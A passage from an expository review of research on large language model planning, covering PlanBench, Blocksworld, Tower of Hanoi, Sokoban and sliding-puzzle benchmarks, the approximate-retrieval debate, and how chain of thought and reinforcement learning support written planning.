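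The model solved nearly all of the ordinary problems. It did far better than its predecessors on renamed problems, though it still scored only about half as well on these as on the ordinary ones. The difference between its Mystery and randomised scores is harder to interpret, because the prompt format changed as well as the names.

Longer problems were much harder. o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions had 20 to 40 steps. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. A six-block answer that Valmeekam and colleagues reproduce contains the same kind of error as the invalid plan above. Its fourth action puts block b on block c while block e is still on top of c.

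A limit on how much the model could write may partly explain this weakness. The number of reasoning tokens it used levelled off on harder problems, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had capped that number in the preview version. The result is good evidence about o1-preview as released, but weaker evidence about how well its method could work with more reasoning tokens.

The team also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory goal, such as requiring c to be on d and d to be on c. With ordinary names, o1-preview correctly labelled 27% of them impossible, gave an empty plan for 19% and wrote a full plan for the other 54%. In one case, it justified its plan by treating a goal as achieved because it had been true at some point along the way. With random names, it correctly labelled only 16% of the unsolvable problems impossible and wrongly gave 11.5% of the solvable ones the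 same label.

A hundred problems cost \$42.12 with o1-preview, compared with \$1.80 with GPT-4 and \$0.44 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fast Downward solved every problem in the three Blocksworld sets in an average of 0.265 seconds, on a personal computer and at almost no cost. The average times for o1-preview were about 150 to 420 times longer, or between two and three orders of magnitude, so the researchers overstate the difference when they call Fast Downward "many orders of magnitude" faster.

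### Frontier models and competition planners

The best models no longer score as low as those of 2023 and 2024. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) compared seven models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google with three classical planners: LAMA, a common baseline in this kind of research, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

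They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from that competition, 360 in all:

- **Blocksworld:** restack up to 477 blocks.
- **Childsnack:** make and serve sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies.
- **Floortile:** have robots paint a pattern on a floor.
- **Miconic:** take passengers to their floors in a lift.
- **Rovers:** coordinate up to 29 planetary rovers that collect samples and send back data.
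- **Sokoban:** push boxes onto marked squares.
- **Spanner:** collect spanners and tighten nuts with them.
- **Transport:** deliver packages with several vehicles.

Many of these problems are far larger than anything in PlanBench. LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan had 1,194 steps, while every problem in PlanBench's main set can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL checked the answers. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem.

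| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 (2024 version) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners. Renaming reduced GPT-5's total by about 26% but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by less than 6%, although Gemini wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems.

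However, random names no longer guarantee that a problem is unfamiliar. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. Renaming may therefore be a weaker test of memorisation for this model than it was for GPT-4.

Gemini's lead over the planners also depends on the mix of domains. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did especially well in domains with repetitive actions, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini solved 44 Childsnack problems to Scorpion Maidu's 23, and all 45 Spanner problems to the planner's 30. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 211 to 201. In Rovers, Gemini solved only 16 problems, while every planner solved at least 28. These results suggest that the best models now compete with good general planners, but not that they are better at every kind of planning.

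Computing resources were also unequal. The planners ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The study also did not require the shortest plans, and the researchers note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding those.

People still repeat outdated claims about these benchmarks. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues cited PlanBench to claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL problems. That figure was too low even for GPT-4 in 2023, which solved 34% of the ordinary Blocksworld set.

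### PlanBench scores in 2026

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report more recent PlanBench scores in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. They compared their system, in which a model writes PDDL for a classical planner, with the same models answering directly. The direct scores below are averages over three runs of 50 problems each.

| PlanBench dataset | Gemini-3-flash (2025) | GPT-5.4 (2026) |
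|---|---|---|
| Depots | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| Logistics | 96.8% | 49.3% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.0% | 33.3% |
| Logistics with misleading names | 97.5% | 7.3% |

Gemini-3-flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, averages about 97% and does no worse on the renamed problems. GPT-5.4's scores are surprisingly low, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same four datasets. GPT-5.4 can run with its written reasoning switched off, and a baseline run in that mode would probably produce scores like these. It evidently interpreted the problems correctly, because it reached 90–100% when it could write PDDL for a planner. Its low direct scores are therefore poor evidence of what the model can do when it reasons at length.

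The marking was also less reliable than in the original benchmark. Instead of using VAL, La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each answer corresponded to the reference plan. Such a judge could reject a valid plan that differs from the reference, or miss an illegal step. When they marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the dataset. This variation is far too small to explain the gap between the two models, but it could explain small differences between scores in the high nineties.

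"PlanBench" no longer refers to one fixed set of problems. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), which uses the same collection as La Malfa and colleagues, lists 500 problems each for Blocksworld and Depots, 285 for each version of Logistics and 93 for Mystery Blocksworld. A Mystery score of 97% from samples of that set isn't directly comparable with o1-preview's 52.8% on 600 problems. Still, the choice of problems is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, and the results that Corrêa and colleagues checked with VAL support the same conclusion.

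### How a model arrives at a valid plan

VAL checks whether a plan works, regardless of whether the model searched through alternatives, followed a fixed recipe or recalled the plan from memory. One such recipe is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers. With five blocks, this takes at most 16 actions, eight to take the towers apart and eight to build new ones. GPT-4's six-step solution to the four-block problem fits this recipe, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed it on their much larger problems. A model that uses the recipe has to keep track of the blocks but doesn't have to compare possible plans.

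Short plans seem more likely to require a comparison, but that depends on the problems. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems with up to hundreds of towers. In most of them, each tower contained at most one block that the model needed for the goal. The shortest plan then clears the blocks above each target and stacks the targets, so its length is

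$$C_{\mathrm{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\mathrm{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1),$$

where $T$ is the set of target blocks and $\mathrm{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks above $b$. To put a block with seven others above it onto a block with three above it takes $14 + 6 + 2 = 22$ steps. These problems avoid the cycles of obstructing blocks that make shortest plans hard to find in general.

Gemini 3 Pro found some optimal plans for problems with over 100 target blocks, whereas LAMA had difficulty at around 25 with a 60-second limit. Gemini also found optimal plans when the researchers described the same problems as abstract operations on a graph, without blocks or towers, though it started to fail on smaller problems. This is good evidence that the model can follow a long chain of dependencies without relying on Blocksworld vocabulary.

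The claim that it tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision" is harder to accept. In the tests that increased the number of target blocks, it solved about 58% of the problems but only 21% optimally, so just over a third of its valid plans were as short as possible. With two target blocks in each tower, it solved about as many problems but only 10% optimally.

Bohnet and colleagues also found that successful answers used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan. They take this as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step. But a model that wrote a draft from a recipe and checked it twice would also use a roughly constant number of tokens per step. Google's interface returned only a summary of the reasoning. In that summary, the model listed the blocks to remove and then checked the list, which is consistent with either explanation.

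Sokoban is a better test of search than Blocksworld, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. A model has to foresee such dead ends to avoid them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Floortile, robots can trap themselves because they can't stand on painted tiles. Gemini solved 25 Floortile problems with ordinary names but only 18 with random ones, compared with 21 for the planner. These successes are harder to explain by a simple recipe than the Blocksworld scores, and are better evidence that the model can take later consequences into account.

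None of these scores measures internal planning, because reasoning models can write out and revise a plan before they answer. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, solved 20 of the 360 competition problems, and GPT-5 solved 205 a few months later. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably caused the improvement.

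## Whether benchmark success is planning or recall

A validator accepts any plan that works, even if the model recalled most of it. Kambhampati and colleagues have argued for years that language models work mostly by recall. In their account, a model answers a request by approximate retrieval. It reconstructs something similar to the many plans, recipes and instructions in its training data, without checking that the actions fit together.

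### The case for approximate retrieval

The account explains why early models planned badly even though they could talk well about planning. Someone who asks for help with moving house will get a list that includes boxes, a van and a change of address, because nearly every such list does. But whether the van can hold the piano, and whether the new flat is free before the old lease ends, depends on the particular move. A model that retrieves typical steps can leave both problems unsolved and still produce a plan that looks sensible, especially to a reader who fixes them without noticing.

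The claim makes a prediction about each of four kinds of problem:

- Renamed problems should be harder, because familiar names are the cues for retrieval.
- Longer problems should be harder, because more actions can interfere with one another and fewer texts contain the whole solution.
- Unsolvable problems should still get a plan, because similar-looking problems have one.
- Novel problems should defeat the model when it has read nothing similar.

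GPT-4's sharp drop in accuracy on renamed Blocksworld fits the claim that benchmark success comes from recall. So do the full plans that o1-preview wrote for more than half of the impossible problems. The prediction that accuracy falls as problems get longer is the weakest test, since almost any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on longer problems.

Supporters of the claim revised it in response to reasoning models. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati described o1 as a possible move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning, though still without a guarantee that its plans would be correct. Kambhampati has since argued that reinforcement learning on checked answers gradually builds the checker's verdicts into the model. On this view, a model can get much better at the kinds of problems it trained on without being able to plan in general. This version of the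 claim is harder to refute because it allows for success on any puzzle that a developer might have used in training.

### Domains the model didn't recognise

Corrêa and colleagues generated their own competition problems, which rules out the simplest form of recall, repeating a memorised solution. GPT-5 solved one lift problem with a valid plan of 1,729 steps that it can't have read anywhere.

A model could still recognise the type of problem and recall a method for it. In its reasoning on the randomly named problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its success depended on recognition, random names should have hurt most in the domains it failed to identify. But the number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the domains it failed to identify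 and from 104 to 97 in the others.

This is good evidence against recall of named domains, but it is not conclusive. The model may have recognised a domain without writing that it had. All eight domains are also public, and some have repetitive solutions that a model could work out quickly.

### Towers of Hanoi and the length of the answer

The best-known case against reasoning models is about longer problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

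- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** make red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

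They took 25 answers from each model at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy eventually fell to about zero on every puzzle for all the reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Tower of Hanoi with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so the answers quickly become long:

| Discs | Fewest moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all |
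| 7 | 127 | Accuracy began to collapse |
| 8 | 255 | DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2%; the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 |
| 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1 solved almost none |
| 10 | 1,023 | The first mistake typically came around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake came before move 50 |

Near the point of collapse, the models also began to reason for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

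Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, blamed the limit on output. At about 10 tokens per move, the final answer needs roughly

$$T \approx 10\,(2^n - 1)$$

tokens. That is about 41,000 for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13, and the limit was 64,000. The objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 discs. But it can't explain a collapse at eight discs, which need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit.

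Lawsen also attributes the failures to models declining to write out long answers. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some of the short answers. But a model that stops early leaves a list of correct moves, and the typical failure in the Apple study was a wrong move partway through.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, and nearly all of the few attempts succeeded. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is poor evidence against the recall claim because the program is a standard textbook exercise that recall would also produce.

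Random mistakes at a constant rate don't fit the results well either. If a model made a mistake about once every 45 moves, as the failures with eight discs suggest, it would solve five-disc puzzles only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Each move seems to get harder as the number of discs grows, perhaps because the model has more to keep track of.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight discs or more. Answer length and losing track over hundreds of moves can't easily explain this, since every request was short and began from a known position. More likely, the model knew the method from the start of the puzzle but couldn't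 always work out the next step from the middle. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, and their search failed because they often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

### Impossible crossings and easy ones

The River Crossing results had a more serious flaw. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original study marked models as wrong for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues now report only sizes below six. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

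Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which a simple routine can solve. Two pairs cross and one pair comes back until the whole group is across, which takes 197 crossings and always keeps everybody with their own agent. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works and few sequences are valid.

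This pattern supports the recall claim better than the original Apple result did. The number of moves hardly mattered when the model could repeat a simple method, but the model failed on a much smaller puzzle that required search.

### Counting squares in a corridor

The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban normally requires a good deal of search, but Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of it in *SokoBench*. Each map is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between, so the only sensible plan is to keep walking in the same direction. They used 80 maps, with lengths from 5 to 100 squares in four orientations, and accepted only answers with exactly the right number of moves.

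They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B. Accuracy fell steeply once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and the longest corridors defeated all three models almost completely. Monti and colleagues describe this as a fundamental constraint on forward planning, but their own analysis points to counting. If a model has probability $p$ of miscounting at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length $\ell$ right is

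$$(1-p)^{\ell}.$$

With $p = 2\%$, that gives 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. The models kept trying as the corridors got longer, since their reasoning got longer too. They often ran out of tokens on long corridors, mainly because they had started repeating the same move or thought, so a higher limit would probably not have helped much.

The experiment with planning tools supports the counting explanation. Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe each map in PDDL and pass it to a classical planner, using action definitions that people had written and checked. Accuracy improved only modestly. The model's PDDL had syntax errors in 7 of 320 runs. In most of the other failures, the model described the wrong map, and the planner solved that map correctly but could not fix errors such as a corridor that was too short.

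SokoBench is therefore weak evidence on whether models can plan 25 moves ahead. In the competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 real Sokoban levels. The PDDL for those levels gives every square a name, so the model did not have to count characters on a map.

Some newer models still fail at long computations when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on circuit problems of increasing depth. At depth 15, Sol solved 10 out of 10 and Opus solved 6 out of 10. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100. With a tool for running code, both solved all the shallow problems. These aren't planning problems, but a model that had to follow a long chain of consequences without tools to make a plan would face the same difficulty.

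### Legal moves that lead nowhere

Solving a sliding-tile puzzle requires both an accurate picture of the board and some search. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a 3×3 board with eight numbered tiles and a gap. Each model attempted the same 50 puzzles with three different prompts and no tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with one of the prompts and none with the other two.

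Most of the weaker models' failures were invalid moves, a sign that they had lost track of the board. Schepanowski and Ling then gave models up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when the researchers also told it what its mistake was and how long the shortest solution was. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, while the shortest possible solutions averaged 21.

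To isolate search, Schepanowski and Ling listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, while GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the limit of 50 moves. The researchers attribute these failures to a lack of planning ability, but each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model couldn't carry a plan from one request to the next or see where it had been. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate fell from 30% to zero even though listing the legal moves should have made the task easier, which suggests that the missing information contributed to the failures.

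A follow-up from October 2026 reports very different results for the best models. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked models to solve 4×4 boards, some with blocked squares, by giving the whole solution in one response without tools.

| Model | Solved, 10–40 moves from the goal | Solved, 50–60 moves from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, Fable 5, Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
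| Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 11.7% |

The boards are easier than their size suggests. Cheng and Ling kept only those with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its goal position. Ordinary sliding puzzles often force the player to move a tile away first, which is much of why they are hard. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, solved over half of the easier set, so the jump from GPT-5-Thinking's 30% is partly due to the choice of boards.

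About nine in ten of the weaker models' failures contained only legal moves but didn't end at the goal. Cheng and Ling treat this as a failure of coordination, separate from mistakes in carrying out moves. But their models wrote only the direction to move the gap. Whether such a move is legal depends only on where the gap is, so a model could lose track of every tile and still write nothing illegal. Schepanowski and Ling had models name the tile to slide, which exposes such errors at once. That difference may explain why invalid moves were the main type of failure in their study but rare in Cheng and Ling's.

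The strongest models were accurate but inefficient. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, and Astra found it in only 26.7% of trials on the main set. On boards 50 to 60 moves from the goal, it used about 71 extra moves on average. It could evidently track the board for more than 120 moves, which rules out a general limit of 25 moves. The extra moves would fit a standard method, such as placing the tiles row by row, better than a search for the shortest solution.

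A game of following links between Wikipedia pages gives a clearer case of failed search. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote sensible multi-step plans for reaching the target page, often through a well-connected page. They still got stuck in loops in 66% and 61% of the inspected games, respectively. In nearly all of these games, the models wrote that they had been on the page before, so they failed to escape the loop even though they had kept track of where they were.

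### Planning a trip

Puzzles leave out much of what makes everyday planning difficult. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. A model has to look up flights, restaurants and hotels with six search tools and produce an itinerary that stays within the budget. The itinerary also has to meet commonsense requirements, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, and sometimes personal ones, such as a hotel that allows pets. People took about 12 minutes to write a plan. GPT-4 met all the requirements in 0.6% of cases, and the other models tested never did.

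This is the kind of failure we would expect from approximate retrieval, because a typical itinerary is easy to write but the budget depends on the whole trip. But the scoring is also strict, since a plan must meet every requirement to pass. A plan with a 90% chance of meeting each of the eight commonsense requirements would meet all eight only 43% of the time, if the chances were independent. Xie and colleagues also found that models used the search tools wrongly, invented details and got stuck in loops, so some of the failures weren't caused by difficulty combining constraints.

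Scores on TravelPlanner have since risen sharply. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the 180 validation requests using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Its system split the work into retrieving information, planning and up to eight rounds of refinement. The result is stronger evidence for the value of that arrangement than for GPT-4o's ability to plan alone, but it does show that the older model could produce the necessary pieces.

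*TREK* (2026), a newer travel test, also includes impossible requests, such as trips ruled out by the route or the budget, so researchers can use it to test the recall claim's prediction about unsolvable problems in an everyday setting. A program marks the answers, without a language model as judge. People have checked the reference plans, which reach the highest possible score. That guards against the flaw in the original River Crossing test, which marked models down for failing to solve problems that had no solution.

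### What is left of the recall claim

Approximate retrieval is still a fair description of models that answer without reasoning at length. GPT-4.1 solved no competition problems once the names were random. The part of the claim about checking no longer holds for the best reasoning models. One unmet precondition invalidates a plan of several hundred actions, so a model that writes such a plan correctly must somehow keep track of what each action changes, rather than just string together typical steps.

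The possibility that models recall the method itself is harder to rule out. Taking every tower apart, ferrying pairs back and forth and filling a sliding puzzle row by row are familiar methods. People also use familiar methods when they plan, so using them doesn't mean that models aren't planning. But several of the clearest failures are on problems that no simple method solves. The evidence that models search is mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did solve Sokoban levels with dead ends, and the classical planners also found those levels hard.

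Kambhampati's revised claim has held up best, partly because outsiders don't know which puzzles the developers used in training. Researchers could test it by inventing new planning domains that have dead ends and no simple solution method, and keeping them private until the test. If reasoning models solved these about as often as competition problems of similar difficulty, recall could account for little of their success.

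## Chain of thought as written planning

Writing intermediate steps gives a transformer more computation because of the direction in which information moves through the network. Each layer reads only what lower layers have produced, so a result that first appears in the last layer can't reach the first layer at the next position unless the model writes it down. The written token enters the network at the bottom, and every layer can work on it again. With $L$ layers and $T$ written tokens before the answer, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from about $L$ layers to about

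$$L\,(T+1).$$

For a model with 60 layers, 100 written tokens raise it from 60 layers to about 6,000.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines the limit on what a model can compute without writing as the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Longer computations have to pass through the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and finds that it mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly across open-weight models. Deeper networks are therefore unlikely to explain the sharp rise in planning scores since 2023.

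The written steps also serve as memory. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models did just as well when those steps contained only the intermediate results. Replacing some of those results with random values affected the final output, much as changing a variable affects a program.

### A wrong move and its correction

Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model might write this:

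| Written text | What it stores for later |
|---|---|
| B has to go on C, so pick up B and stack it on C. | A subgoal and two moves |
| Now B is on C and C is on A. | The state |
| A has to go on B, but A is at the bottom of the tower. | The dead end |
| Go back to the start. Don't put B on C until C is off A. | Where to resume, and what to avoid |
| Move C to the table, stack B on C, then stack A on B. | The corrected plan |

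The first two moves are legal and achieve half the goal, so the mistake is easy to miss until the state is written out. The model can go back without undoing any actions, because no block has actually moved. The final plan has six actions, two for each block. A model that had to act as it went would need ten, with four wasted on stacking B and taking it off again. Without the fourth line, the model could try the same move again.

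If the later lines depend on the earlier ones, the model has compared two courses of action by their results. This is the demanding kind of planning, which neither the rhyme studies nor the steering experiments showed. But a model could also write these lines because texts about blocks often contain a correction.

### Worked examples in 2024

Before reasoning models, people prompted models for a chain of thought by adding "let's think step by step" or including worked examples. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether models learn a method from such examples. They used 261 very easy Blocksworld problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower.

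| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that give the state before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples that take everything apart and rebuild it | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples that build one tower from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The take-apart-and-rebuild method, which works on any Blocksworld problem, brought GPT-4 to 51.3% and helped Claude more than the narrow examples did. These figures, from Stechly and colleagues, don't support their claim that only the narrowest examples came close to the best result.

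The conclusion about size is better supported. The examples showed small towers, and accuracy fell drastically as the towers grew, whichever prompt the researchers used. A model that had learned the method should have done better, because each extra block only requires repeating the same two actions.

Stechly and colleagues found one exception outside Blocksworld. When GPT-4-Turbo had to track whether a coin was heads or tails, its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. This may be partly because a coin has only two states to remember, while the description of a block problem grows with every block. These results are now out of date, since the best reasoning models can restack hundreds of blocks without a worked Blocksworld solution.

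### How reinforcement learning encourages second attempts

Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought mainly from rewards for correct answers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, describe the recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which a program rewards a correct answer in the right format and ignores what the reasoning says. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

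$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success then gets a score of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If attempts that include a check or a second try succeed more often, checking and retrying will become more common, although no rule rewards them directly.

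Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits that already appear in some of a model's attempts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four useful ones: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. After a small amount of fine-tuning on these habits, models that had lacked them improved much more under reinforcement learning. Verification and backtracking mattered most on the number puzzle Countdown.

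*Thought Anchors* (2025) measured the influence of individual sentences in a model's reasoning by letting the model continue 100 times from a given sentence or from one with a different meaning. The most influential sentences were typically those in which the model planned or backtracked, which is decent evidence that such sentences affect the answer.

### Training on failed branches

Developers can also train models directly to recover from failed attempts. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned small models on correct solutions. They then had each model continue from partway through a solution while a checker labelled the results. They used the failed branches to train the model to return to the step where each branch began and give a reason. Training started near the end of each solution, where little remained to do, and gradually moved back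 to the beginning.

When a trained model backtracks, the surrounding software deletes the failed branch from the text and leaves a short note about what went wrong. Models with these notes did notably better on small sudoku puzzles than models without them, which is fairly direct evidence that a written record of failed branches helps.

The Blocksworld test had 2,740 problems with plans of up to 42 actions. The training problems needed at most 16.

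| Qwen3-4B | Solved | Backtracks per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 113.9 |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions | 29.4% | 0.03 |
| Trained on failed branches as well | 50.4% | 4.5 |

The gain over training on correct solutions alone is 21 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives it as 13. Backtracking explains little of this gain. The full method solved nearly 700 problems that the other fine-tuned model didn't, and it backtracked in only about 11% of those. Most of the gain may come from the extra branches, which gave the model a wider variety of positions to learn from. Training another model on the successful branches alone would test this. Backtracking is also not enough by itself, since the untrained model backtracked constantly and solved nothing.

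The value of recovery is clearer in a different task, where the model had to find a route through a graph while seeing only the exits from its current node. It could discover a dead end only by entering it. Training on failed branches raised the success rate of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 3.8% to 76.5%. As evidence that the usefulness of backtracking depends on the task, Beresnev and colleagues also cite *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), which compared training on searches with training on correct solutions in two games.

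### Mazes solved with another maze's notes

A model can benefit from writing text without using what the text says. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this by training small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Before each solution, the training text recorded a run of A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

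$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. A second dataset had the same mazes and solutions but gave each maze the search record, or trace, of a different maze. The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learned from ordinary text.

| Training text | Small model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B on mazes with long corridors |
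|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Another maze's traces | 83.3% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small model did slightly better with irrelevant traces than with correct ones. The gap widened after reinforcement learning, when the model scored 99.5% with irrelevant traces and 89.6% with correct ones, although none of the irrelevant traces was a valid search of the maze in question. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that discusses these experiments, suggests that the model benefits from a consistent pattern in the training text rather than from the text's meaning.

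An irrelevant trace can't carry a partial solution forward, but it still gives the network thousands of extra positions at which to process the maze. Path finding suits parallel processing because a trained transformer can roughly double the distance it covers with each layer. The extra text might also just make training easier. A control with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

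The Qwen3-8B results weaken the case considerably, although Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent with the small model's. Qwen solved almost every familiar maze with no trace, which left almost no room for irrelevant traces to improve its accuracy. On the mazes with long corridors, which it hadn't trained on, correct traces raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, while irrelevant ones didn't help. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before.

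### Where the steps have to be right

Puduppully and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the maze study in Kambhampati, found a task on which irrelevant traces fail. They trained models with 124 million parameters on iGSM problems of up to 15 operations. iGSM is a set of artificial word problems that define quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of organs in each manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and a program can check every step.

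| Training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Traces with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Another problem's traces | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the last two models showed almost no ability to solve problems with 20 operations. The model with irrelevant traces still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably because those calculations fit inside a few forward passes. Longer calculations need intermediate results to build on, which another problem's traces don't contain.

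On problems with 15 operations, the scrambled traces gave about three times the accuracy of no trace, even though their opening sentences are unreadable and none of the traces passes the checker. Scrambling changed the order of the tokens but kept the names and intermediate values. On hard problems, then, having the right values in the text seems to matter more than having a readable argument.

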